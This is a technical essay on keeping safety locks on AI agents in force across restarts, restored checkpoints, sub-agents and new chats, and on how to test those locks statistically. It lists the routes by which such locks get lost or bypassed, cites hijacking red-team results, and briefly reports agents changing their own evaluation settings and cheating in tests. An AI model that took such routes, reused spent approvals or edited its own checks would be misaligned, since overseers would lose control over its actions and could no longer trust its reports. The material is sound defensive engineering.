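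Many latches can avoid the problem. When an employee switches off outside mail, the service needs to store only "outside mail: off" for the account, and nothing about the supplier or the employee's temper. When a detector sets the lock, a reviewer needs to see the evidence if someone appeals. If the service deletes that evidence after 30 days but keeps the lock for a year, a reviewer on day 200 has nothing to examine. Such a lock should end when the service deletes the evidence, unless a person has already confirmed the lock.

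Applying a lock to a person across several accounts requires some form of identification, which mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. If two in every 1,000 new users are evading a lock, an identity check at sign-up also requires proof from the other 998. A service could instead check only people who want a particularly risky function. CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens* reports that OpenAI considers possible identity checks for age a necessary trade-off to protect teenagers. With any identity check, people without suitable documents need another way to appeal.

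### When friction is enough

The example of the angry reply shows which workarounds a lock needs to block. The employee's temptation was worth 1.6 units of effort, and opening a new chat took 0.5. Suppose moving to another company's chatbot takes 2 units and setting up a second account takes 4.

| Scope of the lock | Easiest way left | Effort | Does it stop the angry reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat | New chat | 0.5 | No |
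| One account | Another company's chatbot | 2 | Yes |
| One person | Another company's chatbot | 2 | Yes |

In this case, the lock works once it covers the account and not just the chat. Tying it to the person's identity adds nothing, because switching to the other chatbot is still easier than opening a second account. If the employee already has that chatbot open and switching takes only 0.3 units, neither the account lock nor the identity lock works. Gambling registers have the same limit, because they don't cover unlicensed operators.

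Friction is therefore enough when a temptation is brief and the user wants help resisting it. An account-wide setting with a delayed release is often enough, and it needs no sensitive data. Friction also works when Claude ends abusive chats, because ending each one is useful even if the user comes back.

A lock that users can get around with a new chat, an edited message or a new account will not stop someone who still wants the same thing the next day. In the takeover example, the employee would put in up to 10 units of effort to send the message, and all three ways around the lock take less. A teenager who dislikes a restriction has months to find a second account, and an attacker can automate opening new chats. For a public chatbot, identifying users is easier to justify when the service offers a dangerous ability they cannot readily get elsewhere, such as the most advanced help with breaking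 into computers. If an equivalent chatbot is easily available, the service would collect identity documents from everyone and mostly send the determined users to a competitor.

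## Making the lock survive restarts, restored checkpoints and sub-agents

Users can deliberately get around a lock by opening a new chat, but an agent can also lose its lock accidentally, because the software around it routinely starts fresh copies.

### Losing a latch by accident

Suppose the office assistant's harness stores the takeover ban as a value, "outside mail: off", and checks it before every message. The ban can still be lost when the assistant restarts, is restored from a checkpoint or delegates work to a sub-agent.

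Overnight, the company installs an update and the assistant's process restarts. The harness had kept the value only in memory, so it rereads the settings file, which still contains the original setting, "outside mail: on".

A stored value can also be lost in the same two ways as the employee's typed rule. If a technician restores a checkpoint from 9:55, before the lawyers set the ban at ten, the older value comes back. A new sub-agent starts with the standard tools and settings, including mail.

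In all three cases the software works as designed, and the people involved have good reasons for their actions. Machinery designers reduce people's motive for defeating a guard, but here nobody has a motive to defeat the latch, so the harness has to carry it over automatically.

A new copy of an agent may also act quickly if it lacks the ban. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single approval for a risky action, such as a payment, and left the outcome uncertain. In 10,152 runs with three families of models, the agents requested an equivalent action again 39.8 percent of the time. The rate was 58 percent when the confirmation was lost and 24 percent after a delegation or restart. Retrying is sensible when an agent can't tell whether its message went out, so a restarted assistant may soon return to unfinished mail.

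### A setting that every child process inherits

Linux has addressed the sub-agent problem for ordinary programs since version 3.5. When one program starts another, the new program can receive privileges that the first one lacked. A process can prevent this by setting `no_new_privs` to 1. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every process it then starts inherits this value and cannot unset it.

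The BSD securelevel covers a whole machine until the next reboot, while `no_new_privs` covers one process and its descendants. The second approach suits an agent that delegates, because locking an assistant would also lock its sub-agents and any sub-agents they start, without affecting a colleague's assistant on the same computer.

The setting closes only one route, though. A process that already has enough privilege can still change its user identity by other means, and processes without the setting remain unrestricted. An intruder who controls only locked processes has to take over an unlocked one first. In an office, the locked assistant might ask an unlocked one to send the letter. A lock that passes from parent to child doesn't cover this, so the mail server or the second assistant's harness has to check on whose behalf the letter is being sent.

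The Linux kernel documentation also warns that some security modules may not *tighten* their restrictions when a process with this setting starts a program. A control meant to prevent loosening can thus hinder further protection, so designers should make sure a latch blocks changes in only one direction.

A child process receives the value when it starts, so a sub-agent started at 9:50 would not inherit a ban set at 10:00. The harness can send the change to every running sub-agent, or each sub-agent can check a shared record before each message. The shared record is safer because it doesn't rely on the harness to find every running sub-agent.

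### Permissions that can only shrink

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents more broadly. It presents a runtime, which is software that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs. Agents can acquire tools, write new ones, start sub-agents and return to checkpoints, but none of these steps by itself gives an agent more authority over existing resources.

For delegation, this means that a sub-agent receives at most its parent's permissions:

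child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions

For an agent started from a checkpoint, Agent libOS keeps only the permissions that are both in the checkpoint and still valid:

restored permissions = saved permissions ∩ current permissions

At 9:55 the assistant may read files, write drafts and send mail, and the harness saves a checkpoint. At ten the lawyers revoke sending. When the technician restores the checkpoint at three, the rule gives

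{read, write, send} ∩ {read, write} = {read, write}

and the restored assistant can't send. If the checkpoint came from the assistant's first day, when it could only read, the result would be {read}. The restored copy never has more than either version allowed.

This is the basic rule of a latch in another form. A permission is missing after the restore if it was missing from the checkpoint or is missing now, so

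restored latch = saved latch OR current latch

The rule can re-engage a latch that someone has legitimately released. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at noon, while outside mail is banned, then the takeover closes at five and the lawyers allow outside mail again. Restoring the noon checkpoint at six brings the ban back, because the saved permissions don't include sending. An administrator can correct this false lock with a new grant. A harness could avoid it by ignoring the latch in the checkpoint and using only the current record, but it would then depend entirely on that record being intact.

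Either way, the current permissions have to be stored somewhere the restore doesn't overwrite. If they exist only in the process that crashed, the harness can't intersect them with the saved permissions.

Agent libOS also drops permissions that have expired or that allowed only a limited number of uses. It can set a limit on authority for the whole task, which still applies after a restore. Human approval doesn't replace a missing permission. An agent can gain more authority only through a deliberate decision made outside it, except that it gets access to things it has newly created and, in one special case, to a private workspace that the runtime has just copied for it.

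Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, and none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorized. When Zhang switched off the rule that narrows permissions for copied agents, one of 120 effects was unauthorized. That failure shows that the rule can prevent an unauthorized effect, but not how often agents in real use would need it. The scripts also replaced the model's own decisions, so the test didn't measure how hard a model might try to get around the runtime.

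### Restarting without going back to "allowed"

The harness needs a rule for what to assume when it finds no value after a restart. In Agent libOS, a task's ceiling can include a list of permitted outside effects. An absent list adds no limit, while an empty list forbids all outside effects. In an older format an empty list meant no limit, and the runtime preserves that meaning when it converts old records. Without such care, a ban stored as an empty list could disappear if another program leaves out empty fields when it saves a file.

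The danger is smaller if the harness stores what the agent may do instead of what it may not, because losing the list then leaves the agent with fewer permissions instead of more. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) name five properties that agents with lasting state should preserve, including that their authority and scope do not grow unnoticed. They point out that an agent that forgets everything between tasks satisfies these properties trivially. That is true of permissions the agent gained while working, but forgetting also lifts a ban on sending unless the agent starts each task with no right to send.

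A survey of 435 works found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to govern or recover it, so a designer will find less existing advice on making a lock persist than on building agent memory.

An assistant's harness should also load the latch before it accepts a task or starts a sub-agent. FreeBSD raises its securelevel late in startup, which leaves a period when the restrictions are off. Agent libOS completes its recovery before it accepts work, and resolves interrupted actions before it clears the permissions reserved for them.

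If the harness can't read the store, it should refuse outside mail. A two-hour outage of the store would then stop outside mail from every assistant in the company, including those with no ban. The lawyers would probably accept that during a takeover. For an employee's own evening lock, a warning may be enough.

After a restart, it can also be unclear whether earlier requests were carried out. If Agent libOS crashes after sending an action to an outside service but before receiving a result, it records the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action. It may ask the service for a receipt if the two have arranged for that. Machines that stay stopped when the power returns follow the same principle.

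### Used-up approvals that come back

A latch often has exceptions. Suppose a lawyer approves one message with a takeover document attached, and the harness issues a single-use approval. The assistant sends the message. Then somebody restores a checkpoint saved after the approval but before the message was sent, and the assistant again holds the approval, with no record of having used it.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this situation with simulated services. A service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the used one in both trials, but when the service kept its own record of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. In their payment tests, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the restored agent had generated a new one.

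Such repetition happens in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls and emails sent twice, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. An insider could also rewind an agent to reuse an approval, and an outside service could cause a crash that leads to a restore, so a defence has to work against deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with that record:

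- If the request has the same meaning as a recorded one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. This is the replay.
- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier record. The agent can go on only in an explicitly declared new branch, the fork.
- If it relies on a used-up approval, ACRFence informs the agent before the call goes out.

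So if the restored assistant rewords its letter to the same supplier and keeps the same attachment, it receives the earlier confirmation and no second letter is sent. If it addresses the letter to a competitor, the system blocks the request. For a latch, only a person should be able to declare the new branch, since otherwise the agent could declare it and continue.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one. Only the server-side record of used approvals has experimental support, and that comes from very few trials.

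Xu and colleagues built CapLease, which makes the comparison without a model. It reduces each request to a standard form specific to the tool and keeps one lasting record for each combination of action and human confirmation. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation finds the existing record, even if the agent presents a new token. In a test on 648 pairs of requests, using these standard forms reduced the share of equivalent requests that passed as different ones from 13.9 to 0.9 percent, and no two different actions were treated as the same.

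CapLease also covers sub-agents. A parent agent can give a sub-agent a narrower scope, fewer uses or an earlier expiry date, but the sub-agent can't change the approved action. Creating the sub-agent uses up or reserves part of the parent's allowance. So if a lawyer has approved one letter, the assistant and its sub-agent can't each send one.

Cancelling an approval and starting the action go through the same record, so one always comes first. A cancellation that arrives first prevents the action from starting, but a later one doesn't stop an action already under way. Likewise, if someone sets a latch while a message is on its way, the latch won't stop that message, and the screen should show "one message already sent" instead of suggesting that the ban blocked every message.

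A second design, which kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, did equally well in the tests, so the protection came from the lasting record rather than the form of the token. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can roll the record back, just as LoopHarness's budget holds only if no restore lowers its counter. That assumption can fail in practice. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token reappeared when someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. The company should therefore keep the latch store out of the backup it uses to restore the assistant.

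### What "resume" means in five frameworks

Most companies will build their agents on an existing framework, and how that framework resumes work largely determines whether the lock survives. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six properties a framework should have when it continues interrupted work. The right-hand column applies them to the mail ban.

| Property | What it requires | What a failure could mean for the mail ban |
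|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last recorded state | The assistant continues from a state before the ban |
| Effect exactly-once | An outside action happens no more than once per branch | A supplier gets the same letter twice |
| Fork determinism | A new answer to an old question gets its own result | A lawyer's later "no" has the effect of the earlier "yes" |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects damaged state instead of saving it | A damaged latch value goes unnoticed |
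| Consume-once | One approval starts one action | One approval releases several letters |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved records always lead to the same recovery | Two restarts treat the ban differently |

Khan tested versions of five frameworks that were current in July 2026 and found no two that behaved alike. LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash but not after a planned pause for approval. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint would not rerun completed work, but in the test it did. Because CrewAI rebuilt its internal state from the beginning, the final state looked correct, and the repetition was visible only in a separate record of outside actions. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated some work, as documented. Pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated no work but also left the task unfinished.

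In the most troubling result for approvals, Khan answered LangGraph's question with "yes", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "no", but the framework acted on "yes" again. Tests with two Claude models produced this kind of error in all 80 runs. A lawyer who reopened an approval to refuse it could therefore release the letter a second time.

LangGraph's handling of approvals also failed when several processes resumed the same paused job at once, as can happen when a delivery system sends the approval twice. With 16 processes, one approval led to 16 actions in all ten trials. The framework didn't record the approval as used until the action had finished, so a slower action left more time for duplicates.

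Khan's first repair made each process claim the approval in a shared database when the framework saved it. That was too late, because the process that lost the claim had already acted when it was refused. The second version made the claim when the framework loaded the saved state, before any action. One process then went ahead and the others stopped, even with two processes on different machines. Likewise, a latch is of little use if the harness reads it when the message is already going out.

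This repair is off by default because LangGraph loads a paused job the same way whether someone wants to continue it or just look at it. With the repair on, looking at a waiting approval would use it up unless the request was marked as an inspection.

Khan didn't test latches, and a framework can fail some of these properties without ever losing a latch. But a company that moves its assistant to another framework can't assume that its ban, or the exceptions to it, will behave the same way after an interruption.

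### Checking what crosses each boundary

Ordinary logs record what an agent did, but little about what it carried over from one state to the next. In their November 2026 paper, Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at each of eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, rollback and delegation. The harness runs its checks before the transfer takes effect, so a failed check can stop the transfer.

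When a parent agent delegates a task, the harness records the task and the permissions passed on, and checks that the parent has all of those permissions itself. When the harness rolls back, it records which versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored, and which outside actions had already happened. Neither step needs a language model. The harness keeps these records in the same protected store as the approvals, which rolling back the conversation doesn't change. Each record includes a code computed from the previous one, so that later changes can be detected.

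Keeping the records adds little overhead: most took 12 to 22 millionths of a second to write and averaged about half a kilobyte. In 240 controlled runs, half of them with a deliberately introduced fault, the full set of records caught 98.3 percent of the faults without a false alarm, while a log of tool calls alone caught 16.7 percent. The faults included approvals reused after a rollback and sub-agents with excessive permissions, which the records are designed to show. The comparison is therefore good evidence that tool logs miss these faults, but it provides little evidence about faults nobody had anticipated.

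One of the faults is below the harness, in the server that runs the language model. Such a server often stores its intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat them. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when an application rejects a line of work and deletes it from the conversation while the server keeps the cache.

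In their test, an agent had to deliver a sensitive file to an approved recipient. The rejected branch, which had been deleted from the conversation, named a different recipient. In 25 of 63 cases, the model sent the file to that recipient, although the name appeared nowhere in the text it received for the decision. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, there were no such misdeliveries in the 63 cases. In a further control, they kept the cache the same length but replaced the deleted recipient's name with neutral text, and the misdeliveries also stopped.

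The 63 cases came from seven families of open models. Two families misdelivered the file in all nine of their cases and three in none, with no clear relation to model size. Even without a command in the deleted text, a neutral mention of the recipient was enough to cause misdelivery in seven of 21 cases. LangGraph's own rollback function did not prevent the problem, because it restored the conversation but not the cache.

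The fault occurs only if a server session keeps its cache after the rejection. Zhang and Yang exempt the many servers that reuse stored calculations only for text in the new request. Customers of a commercial model often can't see which kind of server they are using. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording that the cache is hidden and resending the full conversation without any stored server state. On a company's own server, the harness can rebuild the cache, cut off the rejected part, or restore a copy from before the rejected part was added.

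The tool in this test could reach any recipient, and the researchers relied on the model to follow the policy. A harness that compared the recipient with the approved list would have blocked all 25 deliveries, whatever remained in the cache.

### What has to be trusted

No latch is completely secure, because inheritance, intersection and lasting records all work only if certain parts of the system function properly and nobody has taken them over.

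The harness has to read the latch, carry it into every copy and act on it. It also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools with outside effects "read-only" in their test, 97 percent of 9,584 cases became unsafe. If a developer mislabels the assistant's mail tool this way, the harness may let every message through without checking the latch.

The store has to keep the latest value, and the agent must not be able to write to it. Agents sometimes change settings on their own initiative. Several did this with evaluation settings at OpenAI in July 2026, according to a company account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). A store that only the harness can write to prevents this only if the agent can't change the harness either, so a coding agent should not have write access to the code that enforces its own restrictions.

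The administrator can undo all of these protections. Agent libOS relies on everyone with direct access to its database being trustworthy, and Shah and Kathrotia's guarantees don't cover an operator who can rewrite the audit records. A company can limit this risk by giving the power to release a latch and the power to edit the database to different people, and by sending a record of each release to a system that none of them runs.

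Finally, every path to the resource has to pass through the check. Zhang stresses that a refusal by Agent libOS proves only that the runtime stopped that request. For example, the runtime restricts how agents use Git, a program for managing code, but an agent with separate permission to run other programs could use one of them to start Git with all the rights of the host's user account. For outside mail, the paths also include the mail server's settings and any other assistants that accept the restricted assistant's requests. If the ban is kept in those settings, an administrator who restored them from a backup made before the ban would lift it for every copy of the assistant at once.

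## Testing whether a lock holds

An administrator who restores the mail server's settings from an old backup may not notice that the ban on sending is gone, because everything still works. The surest way to check is to try to send a message.

Published guidance on testing AI only partly covers how to test whether a lock holds. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but the paper does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Machinery engineers have a more complete procedure, and much of it also works for software.

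### Writing down what counts as a pass

ISO 13849-2 covers how engineers check that a machine's safety functions work. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue summary, *SIST EN ISO 13849-2:2013*, they start with a plan that includes the methods, acceptance criteria and responsibilities. They then check the design by analysis and testing, and keep a record. For the mail ban, analysis means reading the harness's code to see whether every route to the mail server passes through the check. TechOverflow's *ISO 13849 validation* (2026) recommends at least some physical testing in every case, because analysis can miss faulty cabling. In software, the equivalent of faulty cabling might be a setting that differs between the test system and the live one.

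Some tests deliberately create faults, a method called "fault injection" that Becker's *EN ISO 13849-1 validation* includes in a checklist for engineers. A tester of the mail ban could shut down the store that holds it, or damage the stored value, and check that outside mail stays off. Engineers may exclude some faults, but ISO's draft of the next edition requires them to justify and document each exclusion. A tester who skips restored checkpoints because only technicians can load them should also justify and document that choice, since a technician did load one in the office example.

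*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly advises AI developers to start by stating what the safeguard must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. For the takeover ban, the company might write: "While the ban is on, the assistant sends nothing outside the company from any chat, copy or app that we provide, even if an employee without technical training wants it to, or if an email contains planted instructions."

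### The transition checklist

The tester then lists every event that creates or changes an instance of the assistant and decides in advance, based on the latch's scope, whether the latch should survive each one.

| Transition | What the tester does after setting the latch | Should the takeover ban persist? | Should a lock on one chat persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | Continues with other work for hundreds of turns | Yes | Yes |
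| Compaction | Lets the harness summarize at least ten times | Yes | Yes |
| New chat | Opens one from the same account | Yes | No |
| Branch | Continues from a message written before the latch | Yes | Yes, if it blocks only one function |
| Restore | Loads a checkpoint saved before the latch | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Uses one started before the latch and one started after | Yes | Yes |
| Other app | Opens the assistant in the company's phone app | Yes | Only if the same chat opens there |
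| Software update | Installs the update and restarts | Yes | Yes |

Testing with one compaction is not enough, because summaries lost more rules as compactions accumulated in the tests by Salle and colleagues. A message sent from a private chatbot is not a failure of the latch, because the chatbot is outside both scopes, but the tester should still record how long that route took.

In each run, the tester sets the ban, carries out the transition and asks the assistant to email a harmless text to an outside address that the company owns. The model, the wording and everything else stay the same. The tester should take the result from the mail server's log, since the assistant may be wrong about what it did. Similarly, when a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they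 studied and for how long.

Somebody should also read a sample of the transcripts, including those from runs that passed, because CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and other evaluators have found that agents can use their tools to cheat in tests. Each transition also needs more than one run. In comments on a draft US guide to AI testing, Princeton University researchers point out that the same agent can behave inconsistently on the same task under identical conditions. Shah and Kathrotia add that a result describes a model and a harness together, so the tester should record the versions of both and repeat the test when either changes.

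### Four measures

- Survival rate: the share of runs in which the ban stopped a message that the assistant would otherwise have sent, calculated separately for each transition.
- Cost of the cheapest way round: the least time anyone needed to get the message out by any route, including routes outside the latch's scope.
- False-lock rate: the share of harmless sessions, starting with the latch open, in which the software sets it.
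- Time to a legitimate release: the time from a justified request until a permitted message can go out.

Averaging the survival rates would hide the failures that matter most. If seven transitions always preserve the ban and the eighth never does, the average is 87.5 percent, but an employee can still remove the ban every time by using the eighth.

To measure how often a ban survives a transition, testers need to pair each run with a harmless run that has the same task and transition but no ban. If the assistant sends no message with the ban set, the ban may have worked, or the assistant may have misunderstood the request. If it sends the message in only 180 of 300 harmless runs, then only about 180 of the 300 runs with the ban really test it. LoopHarness used paired harmless runs for the same purpose, measuring how often the agent finished the task in them.

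Harmless runs also show false alarms. In Shah and Kathrotia's fault tests, logs in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording software activity, revealed 23.3 percent of the faults, somewhat more than a log of tool calls alone. But they also led to false alarms in 35 percent of the harmless runs, while the tool log led to none.

To gauge the least effort needed to get around a safeguard, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the time people spend evading it. A test team tries to get an AI assistant to fulfil harmful requests, and the developer plots how many it fulfils against the time spent. When the system would have banned a tester's account, the tester carries on, but the developer adds the time the tester would have lost to the ban. A separate team estimates that time by looking for ways to get a new account.

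The office version can be simpler. The company gives each of ten employees an hour to get the harmless test message out by any means, and records the time, the number of steps and any help they needed. The shortest time matters most, because the quickest employee can tell the others how to do it. Restarts and compaction can remove the ban by accident, without any effort from employees, so for these it matters more how often the ban survives.

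The tester should send some release requests in the evening or while the usual lawyer is away. A few requests should be ones the lawyers ought to refuse, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will also have a fast average response time.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the ban survives all 300 test restores. If it failed 1 percent of the time and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent, but can't conclude that it is zero.

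The general calculation sets the probability of n clean runs to 5 percent and solves for the failure rate p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The exact formula is better for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives upper limits of 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

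The company should compare this upper limit with the tolerance in its plan. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an AI evaluation method in which none of 20 components produced a false signal, which gave an upper limit of 13.9 percent. The method passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 percent beforehand. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the same result would not have been enough to pass.

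The rule also assumes that the 300 runs are independent. If the tester writes 12 scripts and runs each one 25 times, runs of the same script will probably have similar results. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur describes divides the 300 by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. This leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent runs and gives an upper limit of about 3.4 percent. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide. Published results can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested 100 inbox sessions by combining 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message to continue, so the sessions may contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

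### From one attempt to fifty

A small failure rate matters more when the same transition happens often. If a restore loses the ban 2 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent restores loses it is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64 percent

Even 300 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, which would mean a nearly 40 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 restores. Keeping that chance below 5 percent requires a failure rate of about 0.1 percent, and demonstrating that rate takes about 2,900 clean runs.

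If the attempts are not independent, the real figure can be much lower. Suppose 2 percent of checkpoints are in an old file format and always lose the ban, while the others never do. Someone who picks a checkpoint at random and restores it 50 times still has only a 2 percent chance of getting an assistant without the ban. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, evaluators used planted text to try to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. With an independent 57 percent chance on every attempt, practically all the attacks would have succeeded at least once.

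Attempts can also build on one another, which makes repetition more dangerous. Suppose a way round the ban takes two steps, each with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt. Over 50 attempts, the employee has about a 2 percent chance of getting round the ban if a failure at the second step sends them back to the first, and a 26 percent chance if it doesn't.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a test of a four-step task in which ten attempts at every step have failed. If each failure wipes out all progress, these results are enough to conclude that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent over 169 attempts. If progress remains, they support that limit for only 10 attempts. Opening a new chat clears the assistant's context, but some progress can remain because the employee remembers what almost worked.

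When each attempt builds on the last, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial. Ten employees who search for an hour each and find nothing therefore count as at most ten trials, even if they made hundreds of attempts. The upper limit for the next employee's chance of success is about 26 percent.

A shared cause of failure can also weaken a second line of defence. If the harness and the mail server each fail to apply the ban on 2 percent of days, independently, both fail on only 0.04 percent of days. But if both read the ban from the same store and fail whenever it does, they fail together on 2 percent of days. Testing each one separately would not reveal this dependence, so the tester should test both while the shared store is shut down.

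### An invented set of results

Suppose the company tests a first version of the takeover ban. The lawyers set the ban with a switch, and the desktop app's harness stores it for each account and checks it before every message. The harness also blocks mail about a particular deal when it finds a forged approval for that deal.

The company's plan allows an upper limit of 1 percent for failures in most transitions. For software updates it allows 15 percent, because a technician will send a test message after each one. The quickest way to circumvent the lock must take longer than the one minute per letter listed for the review page in the motive table. The upper limit for false locks is 5 percent, and a release may take up to an hour. All these figures are invented.

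| Transition | Runs in which the ban held | Upper 95% limit on failures | Quickest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | 300 of 300 | 1.0% | None found |
| Compaction | 300 of 300 | 1.0% | None found |
| New chat | 300 of 300 | 1.0% | None found |
| Branch | 300 of 300 | 1.0% | None found |
| Restore | 294 of 300 | 3.9% | 15 minutes, with a technician's help |
| Sub-agent | 300 of 300 | 1.0% | None found |
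| Other app | 0 of 20 | 100% | 30 seconds |
| Software update | 20 of 20 | 13.9% | None found |

Every message went out in the matching runs without the ban. The harness wrongly set a lock in 8 of 400 harmless sessions, or 2 percent, with an upper limit of 3.6 percent. The slowest legitimate release took 50 minutes.

The company can't accept this version, because anyone who opens the phone app can send outside mail in half the time the review page takes. More runs on the other transitions would not change that. The restores also don't meet the plan's standard. If the company expects 50 restores during the takeover, the observed failure rate of 2 percent gives the 64 percent chance of at least one failure calculated above.

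Widening the scope could fix both problems. The company gives the assistant its own mail account and puts the ban on the mail server, so that it also covers the phone app and restored copies. It then repeats the whole test, since the change may have broken something else. Suppose the ban now holds in all 300 restores, including the six that failed before, and in 300 runs with the phone app. For matched trials like these, *Physical AI* describes McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose results differ. If the change had made no difference, all six differing pairs would have been improvements only one time in 64.

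The fastest remaining workaround is to use a private chatbot, which takes two minutes. The review page is quicker, so the company can accept the ban for ordinary letters if the false-lock rate and release times have not got worse. Takeover documents that wait half a day for a lawyer still need their own protection against copying.

Widening the scope would not work if the assistant had to send mail from employees' accounts, because the server couldn't distinguish its messages from theirs. The phone route would stay open, and with 1,000 harmless sessions a day, false locks would lead to about 20 daily release requests. The company would probably do better to drop the latch and rely on the review page, unless it valued protection against accidental messages from the desktop app enough to assign staff to review those requests.

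Each upper limit in the table has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. To be 95 percent confident in all eight limits at once, the company would need about 505 clean runs, instead of about 300, for each transition with a 1 percent tolerance.

### Opponents who adapt and routes nobody listed

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative once attackers can study the system. In the same work from early 2025, the strongest existing attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They found at least one successful attack on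 each of the 13 models tested.

These attacks worked by persuading a model, so their success rates don't predict how often a ban enforced by the mail server will fail. But an attacker blocked by the server can look for another way to get information out, such as a shared document that outsiders can read. If the checklist omits that route, thousands of runs without a failure on the other eight transitions provide no evidence about it. The ten employees might find it, but they have only an hour each and no strong incentive to succeed.

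*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until it passes and acts afterwards. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the test.

To test the mail ban, the company could have every app try to send a harmless message each night to an outside address the company controls. If an update or a restored backup had removed the ban, the company would find out within a day, though some real messages might already have gone out. Clymer and colleagues also suggest paying people who report ways around a safeguard. Employees who find one have little reason to report it if the likely result is a reprimand and slower work once the workaround is closed.
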